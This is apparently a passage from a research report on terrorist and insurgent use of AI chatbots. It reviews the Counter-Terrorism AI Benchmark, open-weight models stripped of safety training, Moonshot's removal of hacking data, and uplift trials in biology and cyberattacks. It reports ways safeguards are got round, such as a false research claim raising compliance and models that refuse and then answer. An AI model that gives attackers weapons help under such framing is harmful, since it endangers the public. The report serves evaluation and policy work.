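Horowitz's theory fits best. Foreign jihadists supplied the equipment and training, so Boko Haram's links to other groups seem to have mattered more than how easy the chatbots were to use. Other groups with similar foreign contacts are therefore more likely to have adopted chatbots than isolated groups with better internet connections. Broekaert and Clarke described Islamic State's innovations as often starting with supporters and winning official approval later, but Boko Haram's use of chatbots started with its commanders.

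The sceptics' central claim, that AI makes armed groups more efficient without transforming them, has held up so far, since the study does not claim that any attack depended on AI. The most serious challenge to it is the account of ISWAP arming drones with a chatbot's help. Soldiers facing ISWAP's drones for the first time would see the change as more than a gain in efficiency, even if sceptics could reply that insurgents had used armed drones before.

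Boko Haram's units paid for hosted accounts, so the critics' prediction about private models has not yet come true in this case. The units may have valued convenience or quality more than secrecy. A group choosing today might decide differently because better small models are available, especially if hosted models refused to answer more of its questions.

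## Testing what models will tell a would-be attacker

Former Boko Haram members said that chatbots sometimes refused to answer them. Outsiders can measure how often a model refuses without interviewing fighters or reading a company's logs. They write requests that a would-be attacker might make, send them to a model and grade the replies. This test, called a *response benchmark*, measures each model's refusal rate and assistance rate.

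Responses are hard to grade because a model can answer vaguely, answer in full, or warn that a request is dangerous and then answer it anyway. Some testers combine several measures. The American anti-hate organisation ADL, for example, gives open-weight models a "guardrail score" based on three measures, including how often a model refuses and how often it evades its safety rules. A single score makes models easy to rank, but two models with the same score can fail in different ways.

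### Knowledge and willingness

A model can help an attacker only if it has useful information and provides it when asked. The information models can provide grows with each generation, mostly for good reasons, since a model that can explain chemistry to a student can also reason about explosives. Safeguards mostly affect whether a model gives that information to an attacker.

Suppose a model can give useful answers to 70 percent of a set of harmful requests but refuses all but 30 percent of them. If its refusals are unrelated to which requests it can usefully answer, an attacker gets useful answers to 21 percent of the requests, compared with 70 percent without safeguards. A weaker model that refused nothing but could usefully answer only 20 percent would give the attacker slightly fewer useful answers than the stronger model with safeguards.

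In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyberattacks. According to results published by the US standards agency NIST, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. But on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

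### The pilot of the terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, which also keeps the tracker of chatbot cases, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. It calls this the first AI benchmark built specifically to test for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Developers had already done some testing. GNET (2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content in its benchmarks, and that Anthropic's testers tried extremist scenarios on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines extremism in those documents, so outsiders cannot tell what the tests covered.

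The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed (hosted only). It covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Every request was a single text question in English, without a follow-up or a second try after a refusal. The testers stated an intent to do harm, gave no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

The pilot's 2,500 responses come to only about 92 per model, or three or four for each kind of misuse. A model's record on buying firearms, for example, may therefore depend on one question asked in three versions. Even if all 92 responses were independent, a model's measured refusal rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The pilot can reveal a large weakness, but it cannot reliably rank models with similar scores.

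Around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they began by refusing but then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the opening lines would have reported a refusal rate of 72 percent.

DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32 percent of answers were usable, but its introduction describes this as "about one-third of AI chatbots". The share of usable answers doesn't show how many chatbots gave them. The average would be the same if nine models always helped and 18 never did, or if 27 models each helped a third of the time.

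Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed a research purpose, although the technical content was identical. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so the gap must come from how readily they refused. Attackers can lie about their purpose, so safeguards that depend this much on the stated purpose will mostly stop careless ones.

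Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning and autonomous operations. The same refusal rate can carry different risks, because help with a knife attack may add little to what anybody already knows, while help with a chemical weapon could add a great deal.

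The areas where models refuse less reliably may matter more to an insurgent organisation than the one where they refuse well. ISWAP already had bomb-makers when it began using chatbots, and its former members described asking for advice on planning and captured weapons as well as explosives. Developers would find it hard to block such questions without also refusing many ordinary users. A test set of harmful requests would probably not include the question about jumping a trench on a motorcycle.

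### The web-search baseline and the graders

Critics of such tests often say that the information was already on the internet. To address this objection, the pilot had software run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's answers. This is better than counting refusals, because a model that answers by repeating the first page of search results adds very little to an attacker's capabilities.

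The benchmark would overstate the chatbot's help if the software missed a page that a patient person would have found, and understate it if the software searched better than a typical attacker.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or weapons that could cause mass casualties that went beyond public information. Nine gave answers that the testers judged accurate and detailed enough to act on. These counts depend on how many questions the testers asked. If a model gives a dangerous answer 3 percent of the time, the chance of getting at least one is about 60 percent with 30 questions, but only about 25 percent with ten.

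When it announced the results, Tech Against Terrorism did not say who graded the answers, how they checked accuracy or how often two graders agreed. These details matter because whether an answer is "usable" is a matter of judgement. Two graders who each labelled a third of the answers usable at random would still agree 56 percent of the time, so even 80 percent agreement would be only 24 percentage points better than chance.

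Accuracy is probably the larger problem. A grader who is not a weapons specialist can mistake a confident but wrong answer for an expert one. If a quarter of the answers graders marked usable contained significant errors, the true share of usable answers would be 24 percent, not 32. Graders could also have undervalued answers that looked vague to them but would have told an expert what he needed to know.

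### What the average hides

Two of the 27 models had no working safeguards because people other than their developers had deliberately removed their safety training. These models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. It is reasonable to include them in a test of what attackers could obtain, but they should be left out of any average of how developers' own models behave.

The published figures allow a rough recalculation if every model received the same number of requests and the altered models complied equally often regardless of the reason the user gave.

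| Measure | All 27 models | Without the two altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% | About 61% |
| Usable help | 32% | At least 27% |
| Compliance, harmful purpose stated | 17% | About 11% |
| Compliance, research purpose stated | 42% | About 38% |

The figure for usable help is a minimum because it was calculated as if every request the altered models complied with produced a usable answer. The two altered models therefore do not explain the main result, though they affect the results considerably when the user admits to wanting to cause harm. The unaltered models complied with about one such request in nine, and were more than three times as likely to comply when the user falsely claimed a research purpose.

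The average is also little guide to closed models, which make up only 15 percent of it. It would be about 32 percent if closed and open-weight models both gave usable help 32 percent of the time, or if closed models did so 5 percent of the time and open-weight models 37 percent. Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not determine its rank. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, while the two altered models and two from the French company Mistral came last. The test included only four closed models, so it is weak evidence about closed models in general, but Falcon3 shows that an unaltered open-weight model can refuse as reliably as a closed one.

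An average across models can differ from what users typically get, because they use some models more than others. Boko Haram's units reportedly used six well-known chatbots, mostly in 2023 and 2024. To estimate what those units could have obtained, an analyst would need to test the versions of those six available at the time and give more weight to the ones the units used most.

### A larger test with a different pass mark

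In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported results for more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, some of which openly stated a terrorist purpose. Headlines such as Anadolu Agency's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) gave the share of models that failed, which is not comparable with the July finding that only a third of responses gave usable help. The two figures therefore don't show that models had got worse since July.

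A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). If 100 of the questions concerned such subjects, a model with a 1 percent chance of answering each one dangerously would fail about 63 percent of the time. The standard may be sensible, since one complete answer could be enough for an attacker, but it does not measure how a model usually behaves.

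The failure rate also depends on how many altered models the testers included, because all of those failed. If 40 of 130 models had lost their safeguards, a 60 percent overall failure rate would mean that 42 percent of the unaltered models failed. Adding more altered copies to the test would raise the overall rate without any developer's model becoming less safe.

### Why the testers call the results a floor

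Tech Against Terrorism describes the pilot as a "deliberately conservative floor". The pilot stopped after one answer, while a real attacker could rephrase a question, ask for more detail or try again after a refusal.

An attacker could also try another model. Suppose each of five chatbots refuses 80 percent of requests about explosives. If their refusals were independent, 67 percent of requests would get an answer from at least one chatbot. They probably refuse many of the same requests, so the real figure would be lower. But Boko Haram's units had accounts on several services and could have compared them, and a group like that can get more answers than a single model's average refusal rate suggests.

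However, a longer conversation does not always help the attacker. Gizmodo covered a separate test of how chatbots respond to users planning violence. One chatbot refused to say where to buy knives because the user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. The question about knives would have looked harmless on its own.

The pilot's average probably underestimates what a persistent user could get from these models on the 26 kinds of misuse it tested. It can't be treated as a minimum for the whole list, because models might help more or less with the remaining 126.

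Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation are developing a benchmark that uses AI to simulate whole conversations about radicalisation, including some that glorify terrorist attacks. This should show which models comply under pressure and which detect a worrying pattern. The responses will also be harder to grade, because an answer's danger may depend on what the user said ten messages earlier.

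### From answers to uplift

In this benchmark, "uplift" means how much a chatbot's answer adds to what a search would find. The measure compares two pieces of text. Nobody in the pilot used the answers for anything, so the results cannot show that the answers helped anyone do a task better.

The pilot therefore belongs on the access rung of the evidence ladder, since it shows that somebody could obtain certain information from certain models in July 2026. Measuring task performance, a higher rung, requires trials with human participants, because a reader may misunderstand a correct answer, lack the materials, or already know what the chatbot tells them.

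Outside experts who spoke to DW about the report were cautious for similar reasons. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, thinks chatbots may give an attacker more information faster but probably won't make an attack more successful. He expects more attacks to involve AI but doesn't expect AI to increase the number of attacks. Yuri Neves, who studies extremists' use of AI, asked whether information unavailable elsewhere would make a qualitative difference.

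Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he argues that chatbots add speed, ease and completeness, and that having a "bomb-making coach" is quite different from having a manual. Kempkey and colleagues' comparison of manuals and mentors supports this distinction for lone plotters. The pilot did not test it, because each model answered one question at a time and was given no information about what happened next, so it could not watch a learner and correct mistakes as a coach does.

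Like other lower-ranked evidence, the benchmark is better for ruling out uplift than for establishing it. A model that refuses nearly every request probably adds little to an attacker's capabilities, at least on the subjects tested and until someone finds a way around its safeguards.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

People can remove an open-weight model's safety training, and altered copies circulate on the same websites as the originals. In the October test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about three after somebody removed its safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*). The original score was a good guide to how the model would respond to an ordinary user, but it gave almost no indication of what an attacker could do with the file.

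The altered Llama's benchmark score of three reflects what it will attempt more than how well it reasons. It is a small model, and the score does not make it a capable adviser. Meta told reporters that it tests its systems rigorously and prohibits illegal use, but it cannot enforce that prohibition when the model runs on a private computer.

Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that advertised models without censorship or safety measures. This, too, is evidence that such models are available. Kitson reports that the research found no evidence of extremist organisations using them, apart from one extremist chatbot, though private use leaves few traces.

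Developers can also try to limit what an open-weight model knows. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced a successor to K3, made by training the same model much further, with the weights due by 4 November. During development, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

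*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores from Moonshot's comparison of the released model with a version that had kept the material Moonshot removed. Each model had three attempts to take control of a real program through a recently disclosed flaw, with the program's protections switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
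| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The difference might shrink further if an attacker kept trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, six attempts would raise the scores to about 96 and 99 percent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, though, so the model would probably fail some of them on every attempt.

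The experiment is still useful because it includes a counterfactual, which most claims about safeguards lack. The released version is also still good at programming, scoring 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the removal does not seem to have reduced its ordinary usefulness much.

Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). By that standard, a model that is still good at hacking can be acceptable if attackers already have something better. DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher on the same test, so an attacker hindered by Moonshot's cuts could use that one instead. But if every developer reasons this way, the result is the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up.

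The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. A refusal by a hosted model may therefore only delay a patient group until an open-weight model can do the same job. The delay would be longer for a group that cannot afford to run the largest models. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a laptop.

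Removing data has one clear advantage over refusal training, which is that stripping out a model's refusals does not restore knowledge the model never acquired. Data removal is also easier to apply to hacking than to most of what Boko Haram's former members described. Exploiting software is a fairly distinct skill with its own training material. Advice on how to split up a raiding party or maintain a captured rifle comes from history books, manuals and general reasoning, and a developer could not remove all of that without making the model worse for everybody else.

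## Controlled trials with human participants

Researchers also run *uplift trials*, because response benchmarks do not measure what people can do with a model's answers. They recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to a group that may use a model or one that may not, and give everyone the same task. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

The random draw makes the comparison fair because people with any advantage, whether ambition or something the researchers never thought of, are equally likely to end up in either group. The control arm's results therefore show roughly what the other volunteers would have achieved without the model. Nobody can observe what ISWAP would have achieved without the laptops, because there was no equivalent group without them to compare it with.

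### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals were probably less of an obstacle than for ordinary users.

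All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions and nobody to ask for help. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which arm of the trial they came from.

Three of the five tasks were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered success at all three as their main outcome. For safety, they used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so no volunteer carried out the whole process. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

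| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by about two and a half.

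The result was still informative because specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. If they had been right, about 21 people in the AI arm would have completed the core tasks.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where volunteers with AI succeeded more often and about six days sooner. If AI had made no difference to success at this task, chance would have produced a gap in success rates at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 percent with AI against 63 percent without) and that probability fell to 2.5 percent. This meets the usual 5 percent standard, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and a common correction for this would have required 1.25 percent.

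After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, though the range includes no benefit.

The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The steps come in sequence, and people who get ahead at an early step tend to stay ahead at later ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be.

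In the chat records, the models gave volunteers good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Volunteers who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Volunteers in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching somebody than by reading.

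### How many people a trial needs

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed at a task without AI and 35 percent succeed with it. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

*n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²*

Here *a* and *b* are the two success rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. With rates of 0.20 and 0.35, the numerator is (1.238 + 0.523)², or 3.10. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 138 people in each arm.

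A trial with 75 people in each arm, about the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, would have only a 54 percent chance of detecting the same gain of 15 percentage points.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |
| 30% | 36% | About 960 |

The problem is worse when few participants succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. They had planned for much higher success rates in both arms.

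The last row of the table uses the success rates of the invented militia whose new tool raised its expected harm by 32 percent. A trial of 150 people can be much too small to detect an improvement that matters a good deal in a war.

Small trials can also overstate the gain from AI. With 30 people in each arm, only a measured gap of about 23 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true gain were 15 points, the result would either fall short of significance or be much too high.

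### From attack plans to computer networks

In an early randomised exercise from 2024, RAND had teams plan a biological attack on paper. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 15 teams used either the internet alone or the internet plus a model from summer 2023, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh (2024) warned against treating the result as conclusive, and 15 teams are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

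Later tests of written work found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

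These results are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a model can supply most of a written answer but a person in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices must have been losing or rejecting some of the models' good answers. A trial therefore measures both what a model can do and how well people use it.

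The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* also reports a much larger planning trial of its own, led by researchers at Amazon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some had an AI model from the start, some used only a search engine, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the improvement in radiological plans met that standard, and a retest after Amazon added safeguards found no material improvement.

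One of the trial's other criteria, which compared experts' estimates for AI-assisted plans with the record of real plots, is less useful for measuring uplift. Experts gave the radiological plans a 23 percent chance of delivering a weapon, while only three of 42 known radiological plots, or 7 percent, had led to the use of a weapon. But the experts may have been generous, in which case plans written without AI could also have scored above the historical rate.

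*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial for the AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted simulated cyberattacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those tasks could provide very little information about uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

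The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so this trial, unlike the laboratory one, partly measured the effect of safeguards.

AI developers also run small trials before releasing a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using either Kimi K3 or Beam, a new model from the company Reflection. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". The trial does not support this conclusion, because everybody in it had a model, so it cannot show what either model adds to working without one. A small trial with no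 significant result is also weak evidence that the two models are equally helpful.

### Felt and measured gains

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers chose tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

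These participants were experienced professionals judging work they had just done, whereas former Boko Haram fighters were recalling events from a year or more earlier and had no record of how long the same job took without a chatbot.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten of the original developers, tasks now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, and the interval again included no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.

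Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on self-assessment. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

In METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants worked on the same programming problem with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the pilot measures the gain from a newer model over an older one and doesn't show how either group would have done without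 AI.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, volunteers with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. An armed group that has never used a chatbot may therefore overestimate how much one would help.

### How fast the results go out of date

METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was under way. The trial took a four-person team more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million. By late 2026 the models it tested were about a year and a half old, which is not unusual. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier.

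An old trial will probably understate what current models add, but old models can be the right ones to test when judging past use. Boko Haram's commanders reportedly began using chatbots in 2023, so the models in RAND's exercise were close in age to the ones they had. RAND's task was still unsuitable for judging that use, because the interviewees described using AI for conventional fighting.

### From volunteers to armed groups

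Even an up-to-date trial may misjudge uplift to an armed group, whose members work in very different conditions from volunteers.

| Condition in an armed group | Likely error in the trial's estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching in how to use AI | Too low | The laboratory volunteers had four hours of general training |
| Experienced members to consult | Too high | The volunteers without AI could not ask anybody |
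| Unreliable power and internet | Too high | Volunteers could consult a model whenever they liked |
| Shortage of parts | Too high in percentage points | The laboratory supplied equipment and materials |
| Months to work on a problem | Either way | Extra time helps people with and without AI |
| Acceptance of casualties | Either way | A group can test risky advice, but bad advice can kill |
| Work in teams | Either way | One success may be enough for everybody |

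A trial's estimate would be too low if people given more time learned to ask the AI better questions. It would be too high if people without AI eventually caught up, as they may have been doing with the cells. The lasting benefit would then be the time saved, which could still matter to a group under attack.

A group that accepts casualties can keep experimenting after deaths or injuries that would make a university stop a trial. The motorcycle riders reportedly learned to clear a trench after 18 men had died. This could make a trial's estimate too low, because the group can use advice that volunteers would be too cautious to act on. But a trial in a safe laboratory also misses the harm that wrong answers can do. If a chatbot's mistake spoils a dish of cells, the volunteer starts again, whereas a mistake about explosives may kill the only person who knew how to build the bomb.

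How teamwork changes the measured benefit of AI depends partly on whether researchers report a difference or a ratio. Suppose 6 percent of individuals succeed at a task without AI and 9 percent succeed with it. If ten people try independently and the group needs only one success, its chance rises from 46 to 61 percent. The group gains 15 percentage points, compared with three for an individual, but the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it falls from 1.5 for an individual to about 1.3 for the group. Real teammates share ideas and mistakes, so both group figures would be somewhat different in practice.

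If a shortage means a group can get the parts it needs only a third of the time, its success rates with and without AI both fall by two thirds. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gain from AI in percentage points shrinks by two thirds.

Armed groups can also choose who does the work. In the laboratory trial, the people who succeeded at assembling DNA evidently tended to succeed at producing a virus too. Nine people completed the core tasks, whereas only about four would have if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other. ISWAP reportedly chose which commanders and fighters to train, and its best people may gain more or less from AI than an average volunteer. The laboratory trial found no clear sign that AI's benefit in growing cells depended on reasoning ability or earlier experience, but it was too small to rule this out.

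The choice of tasks is a larger obstacle to applying these results to insurgents. The trials cover biology, mass-casualty weapons, hacking and programming. None has volunteers plan a raid, organise fuel and ammunition for a convoy, or work out how to maintain an unfamiliar rifle. Armies may have tested AI on work like this with their own officers without publishing the results. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists earlier studies, but only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it does not show whether such tasks have been tested.

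The programming trials are the closest match to a documented case, since the weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers. But the developers METR studied worked on ordinary software, and its newest pilot has no comparison group without AI. Neither result can be used to estimate how much sooner, if at all, the cell could have a working rocket.

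## What the field evidence implies for frontier-model misuse evaluations

Like the trials with volunteers, AI developers' tests cover little of the conventional fighting that former Boko Haram members described. The companies set their priorities in *safety frameworks*, public policies that list which model abilities would call for stronger protections.

### What developers and governments test

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has misuse thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

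| Developer | Whose weapons work the thresholds concern | Harm in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, and well-funded teams | Catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices and experts | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Severe harm, and since April 2026 "significant" harm from CBRN attacks |

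None of the three frameworks has a threshold for conventional explosives, firearms or attack planning. Heath lists high-yield explosives among the things AI labs focus on, but the frameworks' risk categories do not include them.

OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths shows how everyday insurgency can fall outside a framework. ISWAP's 92 attacks in 2025 killed 384 people, or about four per attack. A model could help with all 92 without contributing to a single incident that killed 50 people, even though the year's total was more than seven times that number. A single conventional bomb can also exceed the figure, as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing did when it killed 168 people, but OpenAI's framework has no category for bombs of that kind.

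OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). To decide which risks to track under the framework, OpenAI asks whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Advice on maintaining a captured rifle is plausible but fails most of the other criteria. Requiring a risk to be measurable is somewhat circular, because nobody can measure this kind of help until somebody builds a test for it.

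Developers do test conventional misuse outside their frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports responses to harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help planning violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests show whether a model agrees to help. For chemical and biological weapons, the companies also test how useful the help would be, and they have set out in advance what protections they will apply if it is too useful.

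Government tests focus on much the same risks. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up voluntary reviews of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with the major developers that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These agreements cover a terrorist plot only if it involves one of those areas, though officials may test for more than they announce.

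According to Heath, the EU's code of practice for AI developers does not treat terrorism as a separate risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute lists criminal misuse without naming terrorism. A proposed American law would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of AI every year for six years, but it would not require developers to test anything. Academics have run occasional tests, including a West Point exercise in 2024 that analysed 2,250 requests across five platforms. Heath notes that this exercise was not a recurring test, so it cannot show whether later models did better.

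### Rare catastrophes or everyday help

The argument for concentrating on mass-casualty weapons is the severity of the harm they could cause. A biological attack could kill more people than decades of car bombs, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. By contrast, an army that fails to anticipate a new raiding tactic can learn from the first raid. Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity", and OpenAI gives priority to testing biological capabilities for the same reason.

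Critics of this approach focus on what is already happening. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, but nobody has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear terrorist attack. Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, argues that risk managers usually struggle to get unlikely disasters taken seriously, and that AI safety has the opposite problem. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that governments and companies should concentrate on the "operational middle ground", where AI helps groups with routine problems. Hadley has somewhat different users in mind and worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves online.

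The dispute depends on how much AI raises the chance of a biological attack, which nobody can measure well. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 6,000 people a year and chatbots raise that by 5 percent, or 300 deaths. Suppose a biological attack would kill a million. If AI raises the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points a year, it adds 1,000 expected deaths, more than three times the number it adds through conventional terrorism. If it raises the chance by only 0.01 points, it adds 100. The two risks are equal at 0.03 points, and no trial with volunteers can distinguish between probabilities that small.

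Brobst also argues that better information can turn an ordinary attack into a very deadly one. He compares the Oklahoma City bombing with the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed far fewer people, and attributes the difference to the Oklahoma City bombers' better access to information. But they had manuals and military training in 1995, while the Boston bombers had the internet of 2013. If anything, the comparison suggests that training matters more than access to information.

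The severity of biological attacks is a good reason to put the strongest safeguards on biology, but it doesn't justify leaving everyday help unmeasured, especially since that help is fairly cheap and safe to study. The field evidence does not establish how much the chatbots helped, so it makes a stronger case for more testing of conventional uses than for stricter refusals.

### How test users differ from observed users

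Most benchmarks simulate one person working alone, whereas Boko Haram's AI units had trained users who, according to HSToday, could consult outside trainers when a model refused. The average user's skill is therefore a poor guide to what such a unit can obtain, because its most skilled user can query the model for everyone.

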